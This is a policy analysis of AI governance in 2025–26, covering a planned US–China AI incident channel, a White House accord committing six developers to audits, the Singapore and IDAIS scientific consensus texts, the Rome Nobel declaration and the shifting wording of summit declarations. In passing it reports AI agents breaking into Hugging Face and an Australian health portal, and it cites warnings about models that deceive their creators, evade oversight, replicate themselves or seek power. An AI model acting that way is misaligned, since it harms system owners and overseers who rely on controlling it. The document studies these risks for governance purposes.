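In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the US and Chinese governments would each first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and assign technical staff to handle the messages. He thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country was likely to trigger a message. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also interviewed, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such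 as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The first step is awkward for the United States because its incident-reporting rules come from the states. California's SB 53 covers four categories of risk, and California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. Federal officials would still need to get the information quickly to warn Beijing. Each government would also have to admit that something had gone wrong with its own country's technology, which could reveal a weakness to its main rival. Triolo said that how long the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

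### What happened in November

By the second week of November, the United States and China were still setting up the channel, according to a speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on the subject for Washington. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported the speech. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could be useful, since China is outside the network of government testing institutes, but the exchange was still only planned.

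Neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the exchange due by November, though it may have taken place without publicity. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described would extend that principle to other major military operations.

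China's account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quoted passage does not mention military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted in late November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. They have not yet defined a major operation or said how much human involvement is enough, which matters because an officer with a few seconds to approve a list of targets would be involved but have little control.

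The talks did not soften the competition over chips. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced processors, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

The leaders of APEC, a forum of 21 Asia-Pacific economies, also met in Shenzhen on the same day, which allows a rare comparison between a small meeting and a larger one. They adopted a text that Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) calls the Shenzhen Outlook. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026), the leaders only praised APEC's efforts to advance discussions of AI, including the forum's existing AI initiative. Observers had expected China, as host, to push for AI regulation. In the text's 23 points, the leaders also acknowledged digital risks such as data leaks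 and online scams.

Trump promised in his opening remarks at APEC to oppose "globalist" regulation of AI, according to *APEC Summit 2026* (2026) on the news aggregator HeadTopics. Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relayed a Fox News report in which Trump said that both he and Xi wanted regulations. He may be willing to accept limits he negotiates with one rival but not those written by a large group. The G20, which the United States chairs in 2026, had not yet held its leaders' summit, scheduled for mid-December in Miami.

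### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an agreement between President Trump and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company promises four layers of checks.

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or enter other systems "in unintended ways".
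2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company makes the same assessment.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The third layer goes further than the Seoul commitments, which only required companies to explain what part outsiders play. It also addresses a known gap, since nobody had independently audited even Anthropic's safety evaluations by July.

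The arrangement resembles a financial audit, except that a financial auditor checks a company against accounting standards the company did not write. The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. Until those standards exist, an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if they were designed to do very little. The auditor's reports go to the board, and none of the four layers requires their publication.

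Unlike the Seoul commitments, the four layers include no point at which a company must stop. The accord requires signatories to fix "issues" but lets them decide what counts as an issue and whether to release the model in the meantime.

The accord has no legal force, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. But the accord's text accepts that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026). Because the six companies are on record as accepting outside audits, they would find it harder to argue later that a law requiring them was impractical.

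The accord joined another voluntary scheme, set up by an executive order in June, under which developers can give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing and does not directly mention testing. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether CAISI, the American testing institute, would use this access in its evaluations. The government may therefore have access to a model for up to 30 days without evaluating it. An auditor who has evaluated the model reports only to the company.

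On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the government to adopt the term "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. A definition could matter if Congress later turns the accord into law, but it does not require anyone to audit a model. Press accounts of the accord mention no deadline for the four layers, and two months is a short time to judge them. Companies could show progress by naming their auditors and board committees without revealing anything sensitive. Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, had stepped down as chief executive by the time Trump met Xi, so his successor is now responsible for carrying out Nvidia's part.

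### Do fewer parties agree on more?

The small groups were quick. Within about three months of the July attack on Hugging Face, the United States and China announced their channel and the companies accepted outside audits. The UN took nearly two years to get from the Global Digital Compact to the first UN Dialogue. But the small groups' results were announcements, and the channel was still not working in November. The New Delhi summit also produced a declaration on time.

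The small groups also agreed on more than the summits did about severe risks. None of the summit declarations created a way for rival governments to warn each other about AI incidents. The United States is also more likely to take part in small meetings. Some accounts treat the United States as absent from the UN Dialogue, but Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser spoke there about AI adoption and economic growth.

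But the G7 is also small, and its members are mostly allies. It agreed on protecting children, but Washington declined a French proposal for a G7 group to test advanced models. The number of participants therefore seems to matter less than whether those who control the technology want the same thing. Washington and Beijing both have reason to fear an AI agent attacking a hospital or a power grid, and to avoid mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. They have no such shared interest in limiting what their best models can do. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

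The strongest objection is that frontier AI also affects countries that do not control it. Australia, for example, reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia belongs to neither the G7 nor the US–China dialogue, and the accord gives foreign governments no right to an auditor's findings. If an American model disrupted hospitals in Shanghai and Nairobi, the planned channel could lead to a warning for Beijing but not for Kenya.

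Small groups also choose a different agenda. In the consultations before the UN Dialogue, governments ranked building countries' capacity to use AI first, while most other groups consulted put safety first. Two countries with plenty of chips and engineers have little reason to spend their meetings discussing other countries' access to them. After Washington delayed the release of an American frontier model, many members of the American-led group Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to such models. They had little influence over the delay, despite belonging to the group.

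A hotline could not work with 193 governments on it, and a bilateral agreement need not prevent a wider one. Participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing cooperated on specific problems. One example was how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download. If the two governments agree on what counts as a serious incident and what a warning should contain, other countries could adopt the same format. The United States and China could also promise to warn any country harmed by a system from their territory, without giving that country a seat in their talks.

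## Forums hosted by cities, universities and private bodies

Unlike the governments and companies that met in small groups in 2026, scientists, mayors and charities usually can't carry out what they announce. But they can write something that officials or researchers later use, and they can help people from rival countries keep talking when their governments won't. The closest precedents for a forum in one city are therefore meetings where most people spoke only for themselves.

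### Singapore's list of research priorities

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on next. Singapore's national government, which also governs the city, hosted the meeting. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), describes how it was written. A committee of eight researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, drafted it by merging existing research agendas, including those of Britain's AI institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The committee sent the draft to every participant and revised it over several rounds of comments. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

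The contributors, all named, came from American AI companies, Chinese universities and government testing institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea, among other places. They took part as individuals, so none committed their employer to anything. The only American public official on the list seems to have worked for New York City.

The participants discussed which technical problems need solving and left out policy. They sorted these problems into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and controlling systems after release. They also looked for "areas of mutual interest", meaning results that competitors lose little by sharing. Boeing and Airbus, for example, share information on aviation safety while competing for orders. AI companies might similarly share information on risk thresholds.

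Singapore continued the work in 2026. In February its digital minister, Josephine Teo, named updating the consensus as a priority for the next 12 months, in a discussion covered by Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. A second conference followed on 18 and 19 May, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. All eight members of the original committee joined a new steering committee of 14. Contributors now included employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, whereas the official network of testing institutes still has no Chinese member.

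*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. This area includes research on patching critical software faster and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made the report's focus on agents look sound.

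It is much harder to show that the consensus has changed what anyone researches. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an account from the Singaporean side, calls it a "significant international milestone". But the drafters drew the list partly from the leading laboratories' own agendas, so a laboratory could match much of it without changing its work. A year after the first conference, Bengio and colleagues still found that investment in AI capabilities was outpacing work on safety.

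The contributors also conceded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Incentives are a matter of policy, and the 2026 edition has a short guide to which research matters for which policy area but proposes no rules. Leaving policy out probably made it easier for Chinese and American contributors to agree, but it also meant omitting much of what would make companies act on the research.

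### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

A second group of scientists has been willing to discuss rules through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior Chinese and western researchers and some governance specialists meet to talk about extreme risks from AI. IDAIS lists four meetings.

| Meeting | Date | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 2023 | The need for global action on AI safety |
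| Beijing | 2024 | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice | September 2024 | How to enforce the red lines |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that people did not intend |

The participants in Beijing warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Governments had avoided the word "existential" at Bletchley Park a few months earlier. The scientists also named things that no AI system should be able to do, including copying or improving itself autonomously, seeking power, and deceiving its creators, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

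The Venice meeting took up the obvious next question, which was how anyone would enforce this. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR AI, hosted it with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, according to IT-Online. The participants made three proposals, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) sets out:

- emergency preparedness, with national safety authorities coordinating how they report incidents and plan for them;
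- a safety assurance framework, under which developers would have to show their own government that a system will not cross the red lines;
- independent research on how to verify claims about the safety of AI systems.

The second proposal was much tougher than the Seoul commitments of four months earlier, because a company would have to convince a public authority instead of judging itself. Countries could also pressure one another by closing their markets to companies that did not comply.

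Several of the scientists took part more than once. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a list of participants, shows that the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed the first three statements and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed the second and third. Bengio, Yao and the Tsinghua professor Xue Lan were all in Venice and later served on the steering committee in Singapore in 2026.

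This overlap lets one meeting build on another, but readers should be careful about treating agreement between documents as independent confirmation. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel. If four documents agree about loss of control, some of the same people may have contributed to all four.

The idea of red lines spread beyond the group. In September 2025 Nobel laureates and AI developers joined a public call, published by Red Lines, for governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that many signatories had also signed a 2024 statement, whose contents closely match those of the Beijing statement. The new call did not specify what the red lines should be, so, as at the summits, a wider group signed a vaguer text. Governments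 had not reached such an agreement by late November 2026.

### The Nobel laureates' assembly in Rome

The Rome assembly grew out of an earlier one in Chicago. Brian Schmidt and David Gross, both Nobel laureates in physics, started planning the Chicago assembly after laureates issued a declaration at Mainau, Germany, in 2024 (Pugwash, *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War*, 2025). Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that works on disarmament, hosted it with three other bodies, including a university laboratory.

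About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago in July 2025, according to the text published for the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025). UChicago News reports that 13 laureates and 40 experts backed the final appeal, so some participants may not have signed it. AI was one of several subjects discussed. At least four of the ten people named on the organising committee took part again in Rome a year later.

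The organisers put AI in the title of the 2026 assembly. IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) explains that International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) initiated the assembly with the Chicago group and that the Vatican hosted it. In May of that year, Pope Leo XIV had published an encyclical calling for limits on the use of AI. More than 200 people attended the assembly from 14 to 16 July. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) counts 30 laureates and about 20 leading AI researchers among them, and quotes Schmidt as saying that he might reach a million people but the Pope could reach two billion.

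The city of Rome had a small part. Participants held two days of discussions on Vatican land outside the city, at Castel Gandolfo, then moved to City Hall on the Capitoline Hill for the signing, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI*. Magyar Kurír's *Béke az MI korában* (Hungarian for "peace in the age of AI") reports that the mayor, Roberto Gualtieri, opened the final session.

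The declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), has six principles and makes a few precise demands. It states that no automated system should make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also states that nobody should start fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless someone can monitor the process and stop it. The participants also wanted governments, companies and international organisations to enable a "coordinated slowdown" of frontier AI development, which goes further than any summit declaration has.

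Other demands are vaguer. The participants proposed a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and control but did not define "reckless", so a state could sign it believing that its own use of AI was not reckless. They also asked for the elimination of nuclear weapons, a data commons, better media literacy and more opportunities for young people. The text had so many aims that each organisation could emphasise its own. IPPNW led its press release with the abolition of nuclear weapons and treated AI mainly as a further reason for it.

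The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary by Nikita Gryazin, welcomes the declaration as a starting point but notes that the Chicago text had more specific proposals for keeping humans in control and giving leaders time to decide. Gryazin argues that nuclear weapons and AI need different tools, because states can count and destroy warheads, while AI is already part of intelligence analysis and military planning. He would start with smaller measures, such as warning other countries about exercises that involve autonomous systems. Participants in a separate meeting, described in Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, wanted future work to move from broad studies to practical proposals for verification and confidence-building.

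The declaration assigns no one to follow it up. The assembly has since opened it to further signatures (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons*). Clarke (2026) notes in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that about two weeks later more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders appealed to the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI development. The two appeals overlap, but the timing alone does not show that one led to the other. The same applies to November's understanding between the US and China on military AI, whose nuclear part predates both assemblies.

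### Mayors, Dubai and Qufu

Three other forums partly resemble the proposed one, though they offer less evidence. The Mayors AI Forum, launched in April 2026 with ten founding mayors, has the most similar membership. Mayors have no say over how companies train models, but they buy software for schools, transport and social services, so the case for shared contract terms applies to them as well as to health ministries. It is too early to tell whether the forum will agree on such terms.

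The World Governments Summit in Dubai has the backing of a national government, as well as the regular dates and prominent guests that many host cities would like. It covers nearly everything governments do, including AI. A minister can use it to announce a policy or meet an investor, but such a broad programme is poorly suited to negotiating a joint text.

The Nishan Forum on World Civilizations is the closest in subject to the proposed forum. It meets in Qufu, the Chinese city where Confucius was born, and its 2025 programme covered AI and the future of human civilisation. Philosophers and historians may well have more to offer on that subject than digital ministry officials, but they would need to break it into smaller questions before anyone could draft an answer. Neither the Qufu forum nor the Dubai summit is known for producing a text on AI that governments or researchers later used.

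### Why some meetings left more than speeches

The Singapore and IDAIS meetings each dealt with a question narrow enough to answer in a few days. The Singapore meeting also started from a draft, which matters because 100 people can correct a text in a day but can hardly write one. Named authors help readers judge the expertise behind a document, and they have their own reputations to protect. Each series also had an organisation with a reason to arrange the next meeting.

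The Rome assembly had some of these advantages. Clarke quotes a sentence about the "equally dangerous AI race" from the organisers' preparatory materials, and it reappears in the declaration, so at least part of the text existed beforehand. The organisers had also worked together in Chicago. But they lacked a narrow question and a clear plan for what would happen next. With preparation and famous guests, they produced a declaration and attracted plenty of attention, but Gryazin still had to suggest the practical steps afterwards.

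These are only a few cases, and the features tend to occur together. An organiser with money and good contacts can afford a drafting committee, attract well-known authors and pay staff to continue the work, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered. The features also explain a text's quality better than its influence. The Venice statement had a narrow question and well-known signatories, but governments have still not adopted its safety assurance framework. Shanghai's conference had a broad programme, yet it led to a treaty because China's government wanted one.

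An unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy fits the pattern least well. It has brought experts together since 2019 to discuss AI in national security. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits these talks with helping to prepare a meeting between the American and Chinese governments in Geneva in May 2024. That link to government action is more direct than any shown for Singapore, IDAIS or Rome, and it did not depend on a public declaration signed by famous people.

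Two institutions kept the dialogue going for years, which suggests that continuity matters more than a published text when the aim is to get governments talking. Outsiders can't verify much of its influence, though, because officials rarely say whose groundwork they relied on. Private talks also give a host city little to show its voters, and the city may have to pay for several rounds before they produce results.

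## Who attended, who signed and what the texts say about civilisation-level change

Unofficial talks like these leave little for outsiders to check, but each summit declaration has a fixed text and a public list of the governments that endorsed it.

### Which governments signed

Leaders and ministers endorsed separate texts in Seoul, so the table has a row for each. The last row covers a summit on military AI that Spain hosted in A Coruña less than two weeks before the New Delhi summit opened. It belongs to a different series, so it can help readers check whether the AI summits' pattern holds elsewhere.

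| Text | Countries | United States | China | United Kingdom | EU | India | African states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12 |
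| A Coruña (military AI), 2026 | 45 | No | No | Yes | 22 members, not the EU itself | No | 4 |

The Bletchley row follows the UK government's original list, from before New Zealand joined. The Seoul rows follow the Australian Government's copy of the texts, and the Paris row follows the Canadian Prime Minister's list. For New Delhi, India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers, including the EU and a UN agency, so accounts that mention 92 countries have probably counted these two organisations as countries. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) names the 45 governments that had endorsed the military text by July.

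The number of signatories has grown less steadily than the totals suggest. CSIS compares Paris with 29 signatories at Bletchley and 11 at Seoul, but the Seoul figure leaves out the ministers' text, which had 28 including the EU. Counting EU members also distorts the comparison, because only six signed separately at Bletchley, whereas the Paris and New Delhi lists name all 27. Without EU members, there were 22 countries at Bletchley, 22 among the ministers in Seoul, 31 in Paris and 63 in New Delhi, slightly more than double the Paris number.

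Despite this growth, African countries' share rose only from 11% of the countries at Bletchley to 12% in Paris and 13% in New Delhi, although Africa has 28% of the UN's members. India attracted new African signatories such as Egypt, Ethiopia and Tanzania, but Djibouti, Nigeria and South Africa, which had signed in Paris, did not sign in New Delhi. Kenya and Rwanda are the only African countries that endorsed a text at all four AI summits, and Kenya also endorsed the one in A Coruña.

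The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only two that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, the EU and India all endorsed. Of the 28 original Bletchley countries, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi text. These 26 governments had warned of catastrophic harm in 2023, and just over two years later they signed a declaration that did not mention risk.

### Attending without signing

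At Bletchley, attending and signing were practically the same. The British hosts invited a small group of governments and listed the "countries represented" under the declaration. Countries can more easily attend larger summits without signing. Millennium Post's *AI for All* reports that about 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, so roughly three-quarters endorsed its declaration. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Ten more had joined by July, bringing the share to just over half.

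A government's attendance also may not show how interested it is in the text. The American vice president gave the most widely reported speech in Paris, but his government did not sign. China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although a participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called its participation in the summit "almost nonexistent". The summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, so the small turnout may not have been a political signal.

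### Where companies and civil society sat

Companies had a direct role from the beginning. Before Bletchley, the British government encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies, according to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament's website. At the summit, the developers' executives joined "like-minded" governments for the second day's session. In Seoul, 11 private-sector participants, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Samsung and Naver, attended the leaders' session, according to ANKASAM's *World Leaders Adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit*. The leaders' declaration also had 11 signatories.

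The Paris summit gave civil society its clearest formal role. Civil society organisations outnumbered technology companies in the governance working group. The first published list of signatories also included non-governmental bodies, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, the European consumer group BEUC and a Latin American internet association. Hugging Face was the only AI developer on that list. The later list dropped all of these bodies, and it's unclear whether their endorsement had any practical meaning.

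In New Delhi, the heads of several leading AI companies spoke and 13 developers made commitments, but only states and international organisations endorsed the declaration. The opening of the Paris statement had listed civil society, companies and researchers among the participants. The New Delhi preamble refers only to participants "from countries and international organizations", and the phrase "civil society" appears nowhere in the declaration. Campaigners could attend the huge public event in New Delhi, but the declaration gave them less recognition than the Paris statement had.

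Governments also asked less of the companies over time. At Bletchley, they gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and in Seoul both leaders and ministers recognised a "particular responsibility". The Paris signatories only noted the companies' earlier voluntary commitments, and a year later governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Over the same period, several leading developers weakened their promises to pause.

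### How the wording changed

The table below compares the official texts, excluding their titles, annexes and lists of signatories. "Risk" includes compounds such as "risk-based", and each bullet point in the Paris statement counts as at least one sentence.

| | Bletchley | Seoul leaders | Seoul ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of "risk" | 18 | 4 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses of "catastrophic" or "severe" | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
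| Sentences on loss of control | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentences on AI at or above human level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentences on jobs or the workforce | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sentences on developing countries, digital divides or the UN's development goals | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Uses of "human rights" | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

These counts are crude, because the Seoul ministers' text is the longest, which accounts for some of its high numbers, and a single strong sentence can matter more than ten mild ones. "Catastrophic" appears only once in the series, at Bletchley, but people still quote that sentence. The Bletchley text is also the only one that refers to "general-purpose" AI. Even there, governments defined the frontier by comparison with "today's most advanced models" and avoided comparing AI with people.

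The Seoul leaders' declaration was the first to leave out catastrophic harm and loss of control, six months after Bletchley and with the same governments in office in London and Washington. Ministers at the summit restored both subjects the next day, in more detail than at Bletchley. They wrote about models that might evade oversight through "manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation", and acknowledged the need to prevent "misuse or misalignment". The Paris statement of February 2025 left this language out again, and the only risk it named was to "information integrity".

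The texts became more detailed about jobs, but not much more ambitious. At Bletchley, "employment" was one item in a list of areas where organisations already used AI. The Seoul ministers discussed retraining and lighter workloads for employees. In Paris, governments said they needed to learn more about AI's effects on the job market and wanted observatories to study them, which left open the possibility that the effects would be harmful. The New Delhi declaration treats work almost entirely as a question of skills, and promises workers only help in "preparation for a future AI driven economy". None of the texts covers what governments should do if retraining fails because AI can also do the new jobs.

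New Delhi's zero for development is the oddest number in the table, since India had put development at the centre of its summit. The declaration is mostly about access to AI, and its references to "all countries" and "shared developmental aspirations" show that the signatories had considered poorer states. But they avoided terms such as "developing countries" and "digital divide", which acknowledge inequality between countries and invite the question of who should pay to reduce it.

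### From Safety to Action to Impact

The summits' changing names only partly match the changes in their texts. The AI Seoul Summit dropped "safety" from its official title, yet its ministers produced the most detailed text on severe risks. The title of the Paris AI Action Summit does match a real break, as its statement gave safety a short paragraph and much more space to digital divides, energy and labour markets. The word "action" was less accurate. CSIS thought the statement had comparatively few concrete actions for its aims.

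The New Delhi text has more on access than the earlier texts, except on languages, but it drops their wording on human rights, unequal development and risk. This fits reports that negotiators removed "inclusivity" during the talks. They seem to have cut any wording that an important government might refuse to sign, whichever side of the safety debate it came from. The new name, "Impact", describes India's agenda quite well and might suggest a further move from safety to development, but such a move would not explain why India's own theme is missing from the text.

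### Big change, small print

Leaders continued to stress AI's importance even as they wrote less about its dangers. In Seoul they referred to its "unprecedented advancements", in Paris to "a major paradigm shift" and in New Delhi to an inflection point in "the trajectory of technological evolution". The New Delhi declaration is the only one of these texts to mention the world that "future generations will inherit".

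These phrases come close to describing a civilisation-level transition, but the rest of each text deals with smaller questions. Governments did not discuss how people would earn a living if machines could do most work, or what would happen to elections and armies if a few companies controlled the best systems. The Paris summit came closest, with its call to avoid "market concentration" and its observatories on work. Both are useful, but neither is a plan for a transformation on the scale of industrialisation.

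Drafters may have had good reasons to avoid such questions. A declaration takes months to negotiate, the evidence on jobs is mixed, and a minister who signs a text about mass unemployment will have to explain it at home. A summit can also make useful progress on narrow problems, as the safety institutes did with translated tests. The opening language is harder to defend on those grounds, because if AI really is a turning point in history, a declaration that mainly takes note of playbooks is a strange response.

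### What outsiders asked governments to discuss

In September 2025, Nobel laureates and AI developers called on governments to set red lines for AI by the end of 2026. New Delhi was the only summit in the series between those dates, and its declaration contains no prohibitions.

The 2026 appeals focused more on speed. In July, laureates and others adopted the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), which describes AI as developing "at a pace unprecedented in human history". Later that summer, AI developers and corporate leaders appealed to the US government about pacing automated AI development in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at AI laboratories followed in September with a paper on AI that develops AI.

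The outsiders and the summits differ most on this subject. A company whose models do most of its research could improve them faster than its own staff, let alone a government, could test them. None of the summit texts mentions that possibility. The Seoul ministers came closest when they classed "autonomous replication and adaptation", which concerns a model copying or changing itself, as a severe risk. They did not say that nobody should build such a model.

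The two appeals came out months after the New Delhi summit, so its signatories could not have responded to them. The Geneva summit in June 2027 will be the first in the series where a response is possible. But the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had already listed self-improvement among their red lines, so the warning was public well before the Paris and New Delhi summits.

The outsiders do not all want the same thing either. Unions and human-rights groups have pressed governments about existing uses of AI such as biometric surveillance, which none of the texts mentions. The declarations have moved towards capacity-building, which governments ranked first before the UN Dialogue, and away from safety, which most other groups ranked first.

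### The military summit in A Coruña

The A Coruña meeting was the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. The Netherlands started the series in 2023 and South Korea hosted the second meeting in 2024. REAIM covers military uses of AI, which the main summit series leaves out. A note in the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' version of the Paris statement limits the statement, like earlier summit texts, to civil uses.

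The outcome document, *REAIM Pathways to Action*, from Spain's Foreign Ministry, is more practical than any of the AI summit declarations. It invites armed forces to review new AI weapons for legality, keep audit trails, report incidents and make clear who is responsible for each decision. It also suggests crisis-communication arrangements to prevent accidental escalation. Its first paragraph names "loss of control" as a risk, and a later passage warns that AI might advance faster than the methods for checking it, "including Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) or even Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". None of the declarations from the main summit series uses these terms.

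Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea all endorsed this wording, but the commitments are weak. Governments are to "consider" risk assessments before using a system and "encourage" clear chains of command, and confidence-building measures are voluntary.

Support for REAIM texts has fallen. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, counts more than 50 endorsements for the 2023 text, more than 60 for the 2024 text and 40 for the third text a few weeks after the A Coruña summit. The United States endorsed the first two texts and China endorsed only the first, but neither has endorsed the third.

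People who followed the meeting mostly blame politics for the smaller number of signatures, although the more detailed text makes the result look like the reverse of the main series. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, describe the typical REAIM commitments as common sense. They argue that governments unsure of their relations with Washington are reluctant to sign principles that a great power might oppose. The American and Chinese delegations were also much smaller than in 2024, which suggests that both had lost interest before they saw the final wording. RSIS also cites tension between the United States and Europe over Greenland and the regulation of technology companies.

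The drafters also left out the most demanding ideas available to them. These were an expert commission's recommendations on military AI for a permanent dialogue, a central network of experts and a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Despite these concessions, neither superpower signed the text.

### Do more signatures mean weaker texts?

The usual explanation for bland declarations is that every signatory must accept the text, so each additional government can ask for cuts. Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi fit this well. The number of countries rose from 28 to 58 to 90, while mentions of risk fell from 18 to 1 to none.

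Seoul is an exception, because the ministers' text had more than twice as many signatories as the leaders' text but was far stronger on danger. The same ten countries and the EU backed both. The ministers' text added 17 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, and still included a clear statement about models that deceive people. Ministers had more room for detail and may have attracted less attention than their leaders, which could explain the difference.

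A small group can also agree on a text with little about danger because its members prefer that. At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement that Tanner and colleagues describe as aligning them on a "pro-growth approach" to AI. The signatories were partners and did not need to satisfy China or Russia.

The history of the New Delhi text makes it unclear whether its wide support or its weak wording came first. Before the summit, the Council of the EU circulated a nearly final draft that still had blanks for the number and names of the endorsing countries. Many governments must therefore have joined because the text was already easy to sign. The drafters may have weakened it earlier to attract them, but the last few dozen signatures probably did little to weaken it further.

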